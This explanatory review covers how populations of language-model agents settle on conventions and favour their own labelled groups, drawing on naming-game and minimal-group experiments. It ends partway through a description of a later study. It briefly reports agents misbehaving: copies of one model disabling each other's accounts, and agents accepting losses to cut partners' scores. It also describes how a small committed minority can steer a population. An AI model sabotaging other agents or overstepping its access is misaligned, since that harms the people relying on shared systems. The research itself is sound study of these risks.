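# How groups of AI agents develop different conventions and turn hostile, and what causes it

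## What is being measured, and the candidate causes

A multi-agent system is a set of AI agents that work in the same place, such as a shared codebase, a market or a simulated town. The agents read each other's messages and build on or undo each other's work, and over time they develop habits that nobody wrote into their instructions. Researchers describe some of these habits in words that usually apply to people, such as in-group, faction and hostility.

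These words cover very different behaviour. An agent whose instructions put it on the blue team may give a green agent a few points less than it gives another blue agent. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026), a report from the company that develops the Claude models, describes three copies of one model that were each told to rewrite the same program in a different language, and that disabled one another's user accounts. The blue agent harmed nobody and the three copies belonged to no team, so the first case is not a milder form of the second.

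### Agents, copies and runs

Here, an agent is an AI model, usually a large language model, that repeatedly observes a situation, chooses an action and sees the result. A language model on its own only continues text. *AI Agent Behavioral Science* (Zhang, Feng and colleagues, 2025) lists what engineers build around it to make an agent: memory, planning, tools and a set of possible actions. At each step, the surrounding software gives the model one text containing the prompt (the standing instructions, including any line such as "you are on the blue team"), notes from memory, recent messages from other agents and the result of the last action. The model then writes the next action. This text and what the model learned in training are the only information the agent has.

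Two copies of one model can therefore behave differently as soon as their texts differ. For example, only one may have read a rude message, or they may have orders to use different programming languages, such as Rust and Go. Zhang and colleagues compare the model to a brain, which makes action possible but doesn't determine what the action will be. Even identical texts can lead to different actions, because most systems draw each word at random from probabilities that the model computes. A small early difference can then grow as other agents respond to it.

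When copies of a model read nearly the same text, though, they tend to act alike, much more so than people would. When Anthropic started 30 agents on building a game at the same time, 18 of them gave a new branch of the code exactly the same name. So if copies of one model end up in opposed camps, the cause has to be what they read, the software around them, or chance differences that their interaction amplified, rather than differences in temperament.

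A run is one complete simulation of a population. Agents within a run influence each other, so if fifty agents all end up with the same habit, that counts as one observation of a population settling on it. An experimenter needs many runs to estimate how often this happens.

### Four outcomes that can come apart

Suppose that twenty agents keep the records of a warehouse, ten with a blue tag and ten with a green one.

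A convention is one of several equally good ways to coordinate that a population follows because its members expect each other to. For example, the blues might write dates with the day first and the greens with the month first. The two colours may still help each other freely and share everything equally, even though their conventions differ.

Favouritism is treating members of one's own group better than others. Researchers measure it as a difference in points, trust or helpful actions. For example, all twenty agents might write dates the same way and talk to everybody, but when each divides 100 points between a blue agent and a green one, it gives 55 to the one of its own colour.

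Factionalism is measured by who deals with whom. A network of interacting agents is factional when it splits into communities that match the agents' labels. The blues might exchange messages almost entirely with other blues because they happened to meet each other first, yet still divide points evenly whenever they deal with a green.

Finally, a blue agent that is short of disk space might delete another blue agent's files, and it would have deleted a green agent's files just as readily. This is hostile action, which means harming, threatening or obstructing another agent rather than just giving it less, and it can happen without groups.

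One of these may lead to another. Mismatched date formats could cause lost shipments, and the greens could mistake the losses for sabotage, but an experiment has to test that step. An experiment in which agents can only hand out points can't show whether an agent would delete a stranger's files, and a 55–45 split is not evidence that it would.

### Conventions without rivalry

Most of the candidate causes come from research on people, and the account of conventions comes from philosophy. David Lewis's *Convention* (1969) starts from situations in which people mainly want to coordinate, such as choosing which side of the road to drive on or who should ring back when a telephone call drops. One person has to ring while the other waits, because the line is engaged if both ring. In both examples, either rule would work as long as everyone followed the same one. On Lewis's account, a rule becomes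 a convention when people follow it, expect the others to follow it, and prefer to follow it if the others do. Precedent is often enough to select the rule, since people repeat what worked last time.

Two populations with separate histories can thus drive on different sides of the road without any ill will. Likewise, a history of successful coordination within each group is enough to explain why two groups of agents have different habits, so the difference is not evidence of hostility.

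### Competition: the summer camps

The social psychologist Muzafer Sherif ran three studies at American boys' summer camps between 1949 and 1954. *Intergroup Conflict and Cooperation* (Sherif, Harvey and colleagues, 1961) reports on the best known, at Robbers Cave State Park in Oklahoma. The researchers chose healthy boys of about eleven who did well at school, came from stable and similar families and did not know each other, so that background or an unhappy childhood could not explain later hostility. Two groups formed separately, and before they met, each took a name (the Rattlers and the Eagles) and developed its own songs, practices and rules of conduct.

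The two groups then competed in a tournament of baseball, tug-of-war, tent pitching and other events. The winning group would get a trophy, plus a medal and a pocket knife for each member, and the losers would get nothing. The boys traded insults at the first game. That evening the Eagles, who had just lost the tug-of-war, burned the Rattlers' flag. The next morning the groups got into fist fights, and they later raided each other's cabins.

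Bringing the groups together for meals and films did not reduce their hostility; they used the occasions to abuse each other. Sherif reports in *Superordinate Goals in the Reduction of Intergroup Conflict* that a series of problems neither group could solve alone did reduce it. The water supply failed, a film cost more than one group could pay, and the truck meant to fetch food would not start. Sherif and colleagues saw the division between the groups return after the early joint efforts and fade only over the whole series.

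This is the standard demonstration of realistic conflict theory, the theory that hostility between groups comes from a real conflict of interests, typically over something scarce, and that shared goals reverse it. In this theory, loyalty to one's own group grows as a by-product of the conflict. Tajfel and Turner (1979), in *An Integrative Theory of Intergroup Conflict*, accept that the evidence for the theory is strong but point to cases that it fits badly. It predicts that groups at the bottom of an unequal society will resent those at the top, but for long periods many of them did not, and some rated the dominant group above their own. Scarcity seems to produce antagonism only under some further condition, such as when a group no longer accepts its low standing.

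The camp record contains hints that the prizes were not the only cause of the hostility. Before the Rattlers had met the other boys, and before anyone had announced a prize, they heard them playing on what they regarded as their own ball field and spoke of it as an intrusion. Later, a boy whom Sherif and colleagues call Harrison arrived at the first game after the insults had begun. He had not seen what led to them or spoken to any Eagle, but he started yelling at the Eagles too. Competition had helped create the situation, but Harrison could see how his friends were behaving and may have been copying them.

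### How far to trust the camps

The experimenters interfered a good deal. By their own account, Sherif and colleagues included events that staff judged privately so that they could adjust the points and keep the contest close, arranged for the Eagles to win the deciding treasure hunt, and timed breakfast so that the Rattlers would find their burnt flag first. Gina Perry, who interviewed staff and former campers, adds in *The view from the boys* (2014) that the organisers picked athletic boys because they expected them to be more competitive, and that staff supplied the matches for flag burning. (In the 1961 book, one of the boys found the matches.) Her interviews took place more than half a century after the events, and she acknowledges in *Behind the mask of science is the art of narrative* (2018) that many memories were hazy and that the men she found were not a representative sample.

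The adjusted scores barely weaken the theory, because the groups were still in a close contest. The choice of boys and the adults' tolerance of raids are more serious problems. Both probably increased the hostility, but nobody can say by how much.

The 1953 camp is a bigger problem. There the boys had time to make friends before the staff divided them, and Platow and Hunter (2014), in *Necessarily collectivistic*, report that competition then produced sportsmanship and mutual help. The staff even faked a raid so that one group would blame the other. Bazar, in *Journey to Robbers Cave*, instead attributes the failure to the boys discovering that they were in an experiment, and reports that Sherif cut it short. Both things may well have happened. If the friendships prevented the hostility, then competition for a prize is not enough to cause it, whereas if the boys saw through the plan, the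 camp is weak evidence about competition either way.

A later test gives some support to the explanation based on existing friendships. Tyerman and Spencer (1983) studied scouts who already knew each other well and found that solidarity within the groups fell during camp, although Sherif's hypotheses predicted it would rise. Platow and Hunter count this study, like the 1953 camp, as a case in which a shared sense of "us" kept the competition friendly.

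A camp, like a run, counts as a single observation, because the boys in it influenced each other constantly. Robbers Cave is therefore one observation of two groups in conflict, however many boys took part. Of the three camps, one went from conflict to reconciliation, one produced a conflict that the staff could not resolve, and one broke down.

### Labels alone: the minimal group

Henri Tajfel planned to start with a baseline of groups that had nothing to fight over, then add factors one by one until discrimination appeared. He found discrimination in the baseline groups, before he had added any factors.

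*Minimal Group Effect*, by Sánchez-Zavala, Corral Frías and Lucas, describes the procedure. Boys of 14 and 15 guessed the number of dots on a screen, or said whether they preferred the painter Klee or Kandinsky. The experimenters then told each boy privately which group he was in. They said the groups were based on the boys' answers, but assigned them at random. Each boy then divided money between pairs of other boys, knowing only their code numbers and groups. He could not give money to himself, so he neither gained nor lost money by favouring his own group.

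The boys favoured their own group in a surprising way. Suppose the options run from 7 points for a member of one's own group and 1 for a member of the other, through 13 each, to 19 and 25. The last option is best for one's own side and for both sides together. Choosing 7 and 1 gives one's own side twelve fewer points than the last option, but puts it six ahead of the other side. In the original experiments, Tajfel, Billig and colleagues found that the pull towards the largest difference had the clearest effect on the choices, even where it meant giving up other advantages. Tajfel and Turner note that fairness also had a strong influence. The favouritism remained when later experimenters told the subjects that the groups had been drawn at random, which rules out the explanation that the boys were simply rewarding people with similar tastes.

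Critics replied that the subjects were doing what they thought the experimenter wanted, since mentioning groups at all suggested that the groups were supposed to matter. Tajfel and Turner answer that few subjects guessed the hypothesis, and that those who did didn't always act on it. They add that if a mere hint sets off competition, rather than fairness or random choice, this readiness to compete still needs explaining. Their answer is reasonable for people but weaker for language models, whose training text very probably includes accounts of these experiments, so an agent may be reproducing the behavior those accounts describe.

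The effect has held up in humans. Sánchez-Zavala and colleagues cite a 2025 study that found it in all 20 countries it covered, though its size varied between societies. They also cite a 2017 review of four decades of experiments, in which favouritism rose when something made the group more prominent or when the experimenter had primed loyalty or competition, and fell when the priming stressed equality. So even the "minimal" effect depends on the situation. The review did not settle whether people discriminate as much when handing out unpleasant things, such as fines, as when handing out rewards. Some studies find less discrimination with unpleasant things and others find no difference, which is another reason not to treat unequal giving as evidence of a willingness to harm.

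Tajfel and Turner proposed social identity theory to explain why people would give up money for a lead that brings them nothing. In this theory, people take part of their self-image from the groups they belong to. They want that image to be good, and a group looks good or bad only in comparison with another group. Money was the only basis for comparison in the experiment, so the subjects used it to put their own group ahead. The theory applies only if a person identifies with the group, the situation allows a comparison, and the other group is worth comparing with. It is uncertain whether any of this applies to language models. An agent may have no self-esteem to protect and still produce the same uneven split by imitating human text.

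### Five causes at once

A population of AI agents may split or fight because of an arbitrary label, the observed behaviour of an agent's own group, a perceived threat, a scarce resource, or instructions that conflict with another agent's. The Rattlers at Robbers Cave had faced counterparts of all five by the second morning of their tournament against the Eagles: a group name, friends shouting insults, a burnt flag, a set of knives that only one side would receive, and a contest they could win only if the Eagles lost. Their hostility is therefore poor evidence for any one cause. Tajfel kept only the label and found favouritism, in a setting where nobody had the means to fight. Most of the early experiments on AI agents resemble Robbers Cave more than Tajfel's laboratory, which makes it hard to tell which cause produced the result.

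## How agents settle on conventions and why groups end up with different ones

On Lewis's account, a convention needs only a group whose members want to coordinate and have a precedent to follow. Most tests of whether language-model agents form conventions this way use a small experiment called the naming game.

### The naming game

The game began as a model of how a population could come to share a word for an object. In the classic version, each agent starts with an empty list of words. A program picks two agents at random, and one of them says a word from its list, or invents one if the list is empty. If the other agent already has that word, both delete all their other words. If not, it adds the word to its list. Agents meet only in pairs, but after enough meetings they all have the same single word.

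Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2025), in *Emergent social conventions and collective bias in LLM populations*, put language models in place of these simple agents. A typical run had 24 copies of one model and went as follows:

1. The software picks two of the 24 agents at random.
2. Each agent reads the rules, a list of ten letters in random order and a record of its own last five meetings. It then picks a letter without seeing its partner's choice.
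3. If the letters match, both agents gain 100 points. If they differ, both lose 50.
4. The software adds the two letters and the payoff to each agent's record, and drops the oldest entry once there are more than five.
5. The software picks another pair, and so on until nearly every meeting ends in a match.

The prompt describes a game of 100 rounds between two players. It doesn't mention a population, so an agent has a reason to match its current partner but no reason to want the whole group to agree.

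Agreement spreads because agents tend to keep their letter after a match and change it after a mismatch. In a version with only two letters, agents running Meta's Llama 3.1 70B repeated their letter after 99.4% of matches and changed it after 97.3% of mismatches. Once one letter has slightly more users than the other, its users match more often and keep it, while users of the rarer letter mismatch more often and switch.

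Ashery and colleagues tested Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and three generations of Llama. With all four models, the agents settled on a shared letter, and with all except Llama 2, the oldest, they did so by the fifteenth population round. (A population round has as many meetings as there are agents, so each agent takes part in about two.) Groups of 200 agents also settled on a single letter, as did groups choosing from the whole alphabet.

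Later runs gave similar results. In *Benchmarking large language model agent societies against human behavioural distributions* (2026), every model that converged did so 2 to 28 times faster than the classic game, which needs a median of 2,076 meetings. Language models don't follow the classic rule exactly. *Microscopic dynamics of consensus formation in multi-agent LLM Naming Games* (2026) describes listeners that sometimes reject a word already on their list and sometimes replace the whole list with a word they have never seen.

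### Collective bias

Some letters won far more often than others, even though all the letters are equally good and each should win equally often over many runs. Part of the reason is that a Llama 3 agent with an empty record overwhelmingly picks A when offered the whole alphabet. Populations of Llama 3 agents settled on A too.

More surprisingly, a group can favor one option even when its individual agents have no preference. Ashery and colleagues asked Llama 3.1 agents with empty records to choose between Q and M 10,000 times. The agents picked M 50.8% of the time, statistically indistinguishable from an even split. Yet in all 40 runs with this model, the population settled on M. This is an example of collective bias, in which a population settles on one option more often than its members' separate preferences would predict.

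The bias comes from how the agents respond to mixed records. An agent that has failed to match twice, first playing M against Q and then Q against M, next picks M 85% of the time. When the letters are swapped, it next picks Q only 45% of the time. If the model treated the letters as interchangeable, the two figures would be the same. Averaged over the likely records, agents choose M 56% of the time by their third meeting. Later partners are then more likely to play M, which produces more matches on M and strengthens the bias. Testing single agents with empty records can't detect this bias.

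The evidence is uneven across models, though. Claude populations settled on M in 26 runs and Q in 14, and a fair coin would produce a split at least that lopsided about 8% of the time. When Llama 3 populations chose between F and J, F won 24 of 40 runs. Ashery and colleagues count both results as collective bias, but 40 runs are too few to distinguish such small leans from chance. Llama 3 populations did show a clear bias when choosing between Q and M.

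### Committed minorities

Ashery and colleagues tested how firmly a population holds a convention by adding a committed minority, a set of agents that always play one option. They started every agent in the population with a record full of successful meetings on one letter, then added agents that the software made play the other letter every time. They looked for the smallest number of added agents that made everyone else switch. The table combines these results with the outcomes of the ordinary runs, using counts from the supplement to their preprint.

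| Model | Runs ending on M and on Q | Committed agents needed to overturn M | Committed agents needed to overturn Q |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 70B | 40 and 0 | 6 of 48 | 1 of 48 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 40 and 0 | 10 of 24 | none |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 26 and 14 | 5 of 24 | 5 of 24 |
| Llama 2 70B | 36 and 4 | 16 of 24 | 11 of 24 |

The letter that wins more often is also harder to replace, except with Claude, where the two letters are about equally strong. Llama 3.1 populations abandon Q without any outside pressure. The share of agents needed to overturn a convention therefore ranges from 2% (one agent in 48) to 67%, a majority, compared with about 25% in experiments with people. The 2% result shows that a very small minority can overturn a weak convention, but it is a poor estimate of the minimum share needed because it comes from only three runs, with a record of three meetings instead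 of five.

The position of the committed agents also matters. In all these runs any agent could meet any other, but in real systems some agents usually deal with many others and some with few. In *Network topology shapes consensus and vulnerability in LLM populations*, Passaro, Flint and colleagues (2026) simulated 10,000 agents on a network with a few very well-connected members. The median minority needed was 3% when it occupied the best-connected positions, 16% when it was placed at random and 35% when it occupied the least-connected positions.

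In these experiments, a few stubborn agents that interact often with others can change a population's convention, because the others switch to avoid mismatches. Someone who wants to change the convention therefore doesn't have to persuade or attack anybody.

### Group size and basins of attraction

In *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems*, Flint, Aiello and colleagues (2026) studied how these effects change with the number of agents. Running thousands of language models for thousands of meetings would cost too much, so they built a lookup table of the model's responses. With two words to choose from and a memory of five meetings, an agent can have only 1,365 different records. They gave the model each record once, noted the probability it assigned to each word, and used these probabilities to simulate populations. Smaller simulations with the real models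 gave closely matching results.

The experiments used eleven pairs of words that can carry social bias, such as *man* and *woman*, and four models: GPT-4o, Llama 3.1, Phi-4 and Qwen's QwQ-32B. Interaction could strengthen a preference that single agents already had, create one where they had none, or reverse one. For example, Llama agents with empty records leaned towards *straight* over *gay*, but groups of six or more settled on *gay*. In the classic naming game, interaction only strengthens existing preferences.

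Which convention a group settles on also depends on the model. When agents choose between *her* and *his*, all four models start with nearly the same preference, but populations of Qwen and Phi agents settle on *her*, while GPT and Llama populations settle on *his*.

Larger groups are more predictable. When GPT agents chose between *White* and *African*, 60% of runs ended on *African* with 3 agents, 72% with 10, 98% with 100 and almost 100% with 1,000. The group size at which the result becomes certain ranges from 2 agents for one pair of words in Llama to about 10,000 for another in Qwen.

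The state of a population choosing between two words is like a marble on a landscape with a valley for each word. At the bottom of a valley, everybody uses that word. A convention's basin of attraction is the set of starting positions from which the marble rolls into its valley. A population whose records are all empty always starts from the same position, and the model's habits determine which basin that position is in.

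Chance can easily lead a small group to a different convention from the one its agents' tendencies would otherwise produce. In a group of three, a single lucky match can fill most of the group's memory with one word. In a group of 1,000, lucky matches on the two words cancel out, so the agents' tendencies determine the outcome. Flint and colleagues calculate that, for most combinations of model and word pair, either both words can become stable conventions or only the stronger one can. With two word pairs in Llama, large populations never settle on a convention.

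When both conventions are stable, a large population will keep whichever one it already has, even though a large population that starts with no convention always reaches the same one. So a group that inherits the weaker convention, for example from a template left in its shared folder, can keep it.

### A thousand agents agree without a reward

In the naming game, agents earn points for matching. De Marzo, Castellano and Garcia (2024), in *AI agents can coordinate beyond human scale*, tested agents without this reward. They randomly gave each agent one of two meaningless opinions, then let one agent at a time see a list of all the others' current opinions and choose again. The agents had no memory of earlier rounds, and their prompts did not include instructions to agree or to follow the majority, according to Öz (2026), in *1,000 AI Agents Started Agreeing Without Anyone Telling Them To*,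 an article on the version of the study published in *Science Advances* in August 2026.

Most models followed it anyway. De Marzo and colleagues found that one formula fits nearly all of them. Let *m* be the lead of the first opinion, running from −1 (nobody holds it) through 0 (an even split) to 1 (everybody does). The probability that an agent picks the first opinion is then

P(m) = ½ [tanh(βm) + 1]

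where tanh is an S-shaped curve and β, which they call the majority force, says how strongly the model follows the majority. Suppose the split is 60 to 40, so that *m* is 0.2. With β = 1, an agent joins the larger side about 60% of the time, so the split merely reproduces itself. With β = 3 it does so 77% of the time, and the lead grows. Below β = 1, any lead fades. To reach complete agreement in a reasonable time, a group of N agents needs β to be above roughly half the natural logarithm of N, which is about 2 for 50 agents and 3.5 for 1,000.

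For most models, β falls as the group grows, so each of these models has a group size beyond which agreement becomes very unlikely. De Marzo and colleagues estimate this limit at about 30 agents for Llama 3 70B, 80 for GPT-4o and 1,000 for GPT-4 Turbo, though the GPT-4 Turbo result at 1,000 agents comes from a single run. For Claude 3.5 Sonnet, β was still well above the threshold at 1,000 agents, the largest group they tried.

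This seems to contradict Flint and colleagues, who found that larger populations were more decisive. The results differ because an agent in the naming game reads five past meetings regardless of group size, while here it reads a list that grows with the group. Most models follow the majority less reliably when the list is longer.

In one simulation, 150 Llama agents split step by step into smaller groups that agreed internally. The experimenters had programmed the software to divide a group by opinion whenever it failed to agree in time, so the result looks like factionalism even though no agent decided to leave or avoid anyone.

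### When separate groups diverge

Suppose two groups work in isolation, and each adopts option A with probability *p* and option B otherwise. The first group may adopt A and the second B, or the reverse, and each of these outcomes has probability *p*(1−*p*). The chance that the groups differ is therefore 2*p*(1−*p*), which is highest at *p* = 0.5, where it is 50%, and falls to 9.5% at *p* = 0.95.

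Going by the results for GPT on *White* and *African*, two isolated groups of 3 agents would settle on different conventions 48% of the time, two groups of 10 would do so 40% of the time, and two groups of 100 just under 4%. Two groups of 1,000 would almost never differ. A strong shared bias can lead copies of one model to the same convention without any contact, so if two teams of Claude agents name their files the same way, that is not evidence that they have communicated.

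*In Search of Machine Normativity* (Anagnou and Salge, 2026) proposes a test for whether a group has a norm. One requirement is that repeated runs under similar conditions can settle on different behaviour, as Indian villages with similar soil and rainfall settle on different terms for sharing a harvest. If every run gives the same result, the structure of the situation has fixed the outcome. By this standard, the Llama populations that chose M in all 40 runs hardly have a convention, because their agreement reflects the model's tendencies more than anything that happened in each group.

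Groups are much more likely to settle on different conventions when they have many options. Two groups choosing among ten equally likely letters would differ 90% of the time. Groups are also much more likely to diverge when the model has no bias toward either option, as in the experiment by De Marzo and colleagues. Their formula treats the two opinions alike, so the winner depends on the random starting opinions and on chance, and two groups of 1,000 agents would differ about half the time.

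Groups built on different models can also settle on different conventions. If one group adopts A with probability *p* and the other with probability *q*, they differ with probability p(1−q) + q(1−p). With p = 0.95 and q = 0.05, this is 90.5%. Here the groups differ because their models have strong, opposite biases, as with the Qwen and GPT populations that settled on *her* and *his*.

Groups made up of copies of one model can reliably settle on different conventions depending on which agents talk to each other. In simulations by Passaro and colleagues, large GPT populations choosing between *she* and *he* always settled on *she* when any agent could meet any other. When each agent had only four fixed partners, they settled on *he* in 95% of runs with 10,000 agents and in every run with 100,000. Such reversals are rare, however. In 40 of the 42 combinations of model and word pair that always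 reached agreement, the same word won most runs on every network.

One population can hold several conventions at once. In *Exploring the Topology and Memory of Consensus*, Mehdizadeh and Hilbert (2026) placed 16 agents running Gemini 2.0 Flash on fixed networks. Each agent had three neighbours and chose from ten letters. Over 432 runs, more letters stayed in use when networks were tightly clustered rather than well mixed, and when agents had longer memories. Neighbours in the clustered networks still matched about 90% of the time, because each cluster had its own letter. Agents on the borders between clusters matched less often.

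*Copying explains the collective behavior of AI agents in the wild* (2026) reports a similar pattern outside the laboratory. It examines 17 pairs of competing forms, such as "relay" and "bridge", in text that agents wrote on shared pages. An agent's wording was tied more closely to the page it was writing on than to anything else. Two uses on the same page therefore matched more often than two uses on different pages, and the population developed a patchwork of local habits. Nobody logged what the agents had read, so the paper infers copying from the pattern, but a simple copying model reproduces most of the patchwork.

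### When groups with different conventions meet

This problem is older than language models. Agents trained to play cooperative games with copies of themselves often developed private signals. In the card game Hanabi, where players can give only a few limited hints, one team might use a hint about red cards to mean "play your newest card", while another might use it to mean "throw it away". Each team can play very well on its own but badly when a player from the other team joins. *ConventionPlay* (2026) defines two agents' conventions as compatible if the agents score well together.

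One remedy is other-play, a training method from 2020 that randomly renames interchangeable things, such as card colours, for one of the partners. Signals that rely on arbitrary names then stop working, so the agents learn signals that a stranger could also work out.

Researchers in emergent communication, the study of artificial agents that invent their own signals, have also studied what happens when separate communities meet. In 2019, Graesser, Cho and Kiela found that when two communities of small neural networks came into contact, they either adopted the larger community's language or, if evenly matched, developed a new and simpler mixture. In *Cultural Evolution Drives the Emergence of Conventions in Neural Emergent Communication* (2026), populations in which some agents only spoke and others only listened communicated with 95% success even without a common language, because the listeners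 learned each speaker's usage. They needed about 20 million interactions to get there, while agents that both spoke and listened needed 500,000.

No experiment seems to have let two populations of language models form conventions in isolation, then brought them together and given them some way to help or harm each other. One of the two closest designs in work published in 2025 and 2026 uses a committed minority, a small group of agents that never give up their own convention. In one run in *Benchmarking large language model agent societies against human behavioural distributions*, six such agents converted a population of 24 within 162 meetings. But these agents followed a fixed script, and the others could only switch or keep losing points.

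The other study, *AI agents reshape consensus formation in human groups* (2026), had people and AI agents agree on a description, starting from noticeably different wording. Each side moved towards the other's wording, and how far depended on the share of agents in the group. People showed a mild bias against partners they took to be AIs. They were less willing to adopt those partners' wording, though this reluctance shrank when agents were numerous.

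These studies show that differences in conventions cause mismatches, lost points and worse results for agents on the border between two groups. None of them shows that these differences cause hostility. Nearly all of the experiments gave agents no way to take hostile action, so it is still an open question whether agents would respond to such failures with hostility.

In one small exception, which Ashery and colleagues mention in their supplement, agents in the naming game often treated their partner as an opponent and sometimes accepted a loss to reduce the partner's score. They don't report how often this happened or whether it was more common between agents with different letters. It shows that agents can use a mismatch to hurt a partner even in a game where both gain from matching, but it isn't evidence about how groups treat each other, because the agents didn't know that any groups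 existed.

### Are the models reciting a known game?

Barrie and Törnberg (2025), in *Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage*, raise two objections to the claim that these conventions emerge spontaneously. They first argue that after a match, the software cuts an agent's inventory down to the matching letter, as in the classic game, so it is trivial that the agent uses that letter again.

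The second, broader objection is that the models' training data very probably includes the research literature on coordination games, so the agents may be reproducing results from it. To check this, Barrie and Törnberg showed 14 models the rules of the game and asked whether it resembled a known theory, what the best move is after a success, and how the game would end. Most models identified it as a coordination game and answered that the best move was to repeat whatever had worked. Many, though fewer, also predicted that everyone would converge.

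In their *Reply to "Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage"* (2025), Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli defend the cutting-down as a standard part of the naming game. Later experiments by Flint and colleagues, and by Mehdizadeh and Hilbert, provide a better answer because they show that shared conventions form without it. In these experiments, agents are offered every option every time, and their records change only by adding each new result and dropping the oldest.

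On whether the models are reciting training data, the reply points out that they misread the situation. When asked whether they faced one player or a whole population, every model tested said one player in all five repetitions. The models recommended locking in the first successful letter, but this would hinder agreement across the group, because different pairs succeed on different letters at first. Recitation also fits poorly with the other findings. An agent reciting the textbook strategy would keep a convention that works, yet small minorities overturn conventions, and Llama 3.1 populations drop Q without outside pressure.

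Training data probably doesn't explain which option wins, since no textbook reports that M beats Q or that a preference reverses in groups of six. It could more plausibly explain why groups converge at all. An agent needs no knowledge of populations to repeat what worked and change what didn't, and a model could easily have learned that rule from accounts of similar games. This matters for the claim that agents organise themselves as people do, but less for predicting what deployed agents will do in similar situations, since they were trained on the same texts.

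The objection is stronger when the literature predicts a particular direction. Ashery and colleagues say they chose a game with equivalent options partly for this reason. In early 2024 they had informally tested the ultimatum game, in which one player proposes how to split a sum and the other can reject it, and most models' responses attributed their choices to published research. Tajfel's experiments have the same problem. One way to avoid this problem is to use scripted histories, which keep the scenario the same and change only the record that the agent reads.

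## What an arbitrary group label does by itself

An arbitrary group label carries no information about the task, so it gives an agent no reason to prefer one stranger to another. Researchers have used versions of Tajfel's minimal-group task to test whether language models respond to such labels anyway.

### Dividing ten points

*Why LLM Agents Favor Their Group* (Chen, 2026) uses a prompt that might put the agent in the Blue group and ask it to split ten points between a Blue agent and a Gold one. The prompt includes the line "Points go to them; you receive nothing either way." Favouritism is the number of points for the agent's own group minus the number for the other group, so an even split scores 0 and giving everything to the Blue agent scores 10. A model may also prefer one of the two for a reason unrelated to the labels, such as the order of their names, so Chen asks the same question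 with the labels hidden and subtracts that score. The difference is the label effect, which is the favouritism that a visible label produces in agents with no shared history.

Many models show a large label effect. It is 6.2 points for OpenAI's gpt-4.1-mini, a split of about 8 to 2, and 9.6 points for gpt-5.6-terra, which gives its own group nearly everything. The small gpt-4.1-nano has an effect of only 1.6 points, and gpt-6-astra, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Claude Opus 5.5 split the points evenly, showing no effect. Recent models are therefore at both extremes.

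*Toward a social psychology of AI* (2026), by the independent researcher Messi Lee, also reports that language-model agents reproduce the human minimal-group bias. According to Chen, it uses single decisions in which the agent loses nothing by giving, like every other published one-shot study of this kind that Chen knows of. These designs follow Tajfel's original experiment, in which the boys could not keep any money either. With language models, though, the effect mostly disappears once an agent can keep points for itself.

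Even when giving is free, the result depends heavily on wording. When Chen deleted the statement that the agent receives nothing, the share of all-or-nothing splits fell from more than half to a quarter. Calling the groups "teams" raised the label effect to its maximum in two models. Chen thinks a free split between two labelled strangers prompts the model to play the part of a group member. If so, the size of the effect would be a poor guide to how the same model behaves when the choice involves more than group membership.

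Refusals can distort the scores too. *Recognition, Simulation, and Refusal* (2026) gave a minimal-group task to gpt-oss-120B, an open model from OpenAI. In one version of the task, the model refused 23.8% of the allocations when it had no persona, but only about 2% when it had an agreeable or a disagreeable one. When refusal rates differ between prompts, a difference in the remaining answers may reflect which questions the model answered.

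### When the other group is human

In *When Agents See Humans as the Outgroup*, Wang, Gu and colleagues (2026) used payoff tables closer to Tajfel's. They created 64 agents, each playing a student at the same school, and randomly divided them into two groups of 32. On each trial, an agent chose one of 13 columns, each of which set the payoffs for two other students. In one table, column 1 gives the first student 18 points and the second 6, column 7 gives both 12, and column 13 gives the first 7 and the second 18. A mean choice near column 7 is roughly even-handed, and a lower mean favours the first student.

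When one student came from each group, the agents tended to favour the one from their own group. The three tables below differ in how much the other student loses for each point the agent's own group gains.

| Loss to the other student per point gained | Mean column when the other group was agents | Mean column when the other group was human |
|---|---|---|
| 2 points | 4.67 | 6.73 |
| 1 point | 4.17 | 6.72 |
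| Half a point | 2.84 | 6.95 |

When both students came from the same group, so favouritism was impossible, the means were between about 6.5 and 7.1. In the one-point table, the agents chose, on average, close to 15 points for their own group and 9 for the other.

In the two-point and half-point tables, most steps towards the agent's own group widen the gap between the two students by the same six points. An agent that maximised its group's lead, as many of Tajfel's boys did, would have moved equally far towards its own group in both. Wang and colleagues' agents moved much further when the other student lost less. Even so, their average choice in the two-point table fell between columns that took 5 and 9 points from the other student, although the middle column would have taken no points from either student. The agents accepted a loss to the other group in exchange for a gain to their own,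 but they don't seem to have sought that loss.

These decisions weren't quite independent. The agents wrote a short reflection after each trial and reread it later, and their choices between the groups favoured their own group more as the trials went on. Part of the average may therefore come from agents following their own earlier notes.

The favouritism disappeared when the prompt described everyone in the other group as human. Wang and colleagues suggest that models have learned a norm of consideration for people, which overrides the group bias when a person appears to be involved. In line with this, the bias returned when an agent's profile or memory was altered to include the false claim that its counterparts were not human.

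Labels also affect whose answers an agent accepts, and people are an exception here too. In *LLMs Trust Their Own*, Soffer, Shwartz-Ziv and Shani (2026) gave 12 open models questions with one right answer, along with the answers of seven peers who all made the same mistake. Without labels, the models abandoned their own answer for the wrong one 13.3% of the time. When one sentence put the model in Group Blue, the rate rose to 16.4% if the peers were also Blue and fell to 4.2% if they were Green. The label thus reduced trust in outsiders more than it increased trust in the model's own group. Discounting outsiders improved accuracy here only because the experimenters had made every peer wrong.

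When the peers were human and the model was told that it was an AI, the figure was 11.8%, too close to 13.3% to count as a difference. Soffer and colleagues suggest, much as Wang does, that training rewards deference to people. They also offer a simpler explanation, that models may assume unlabelled participants in a study are human, so calling them human changes nothing. The second explanation doesn't apply to the payoff tables, where choices involving one group were compared with choices involving both.

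Asking the models to reason before answering reduced the effect of the colour labels. When they reasoned first, the models adopted the wrong answer 6.7% of the time without labels, 8.0% with Blue peers and 4.8% with Green peers.

In *Truth or Tribe* (Lei, Wang and colleagues, 2026), agents had detailed personas, and a peer counted as in-group if its persona resembled the agent's own. Agents accepted wrong answers from similar peers more often than from dissimilar ones, and hiding the personas brought the difference close to zero. This is not evidence about arbitrary labels, because a persona describes a peer's occupation and interests, which could be a reason to trust that peer on some questions.

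### Twenty agents and two invented names

Lee's earlier study, *Human-Like In-Group Bias in Instruction-Tuned Language Model Agents* (2026), examines whole populations rather than single decisions. Each run lasts 500 turns and has 20 copies of one model, ten with the invented label Kappa and ten with Tilon. On each turn, one agent meets a randomly chosen partner and picks one of six actions.

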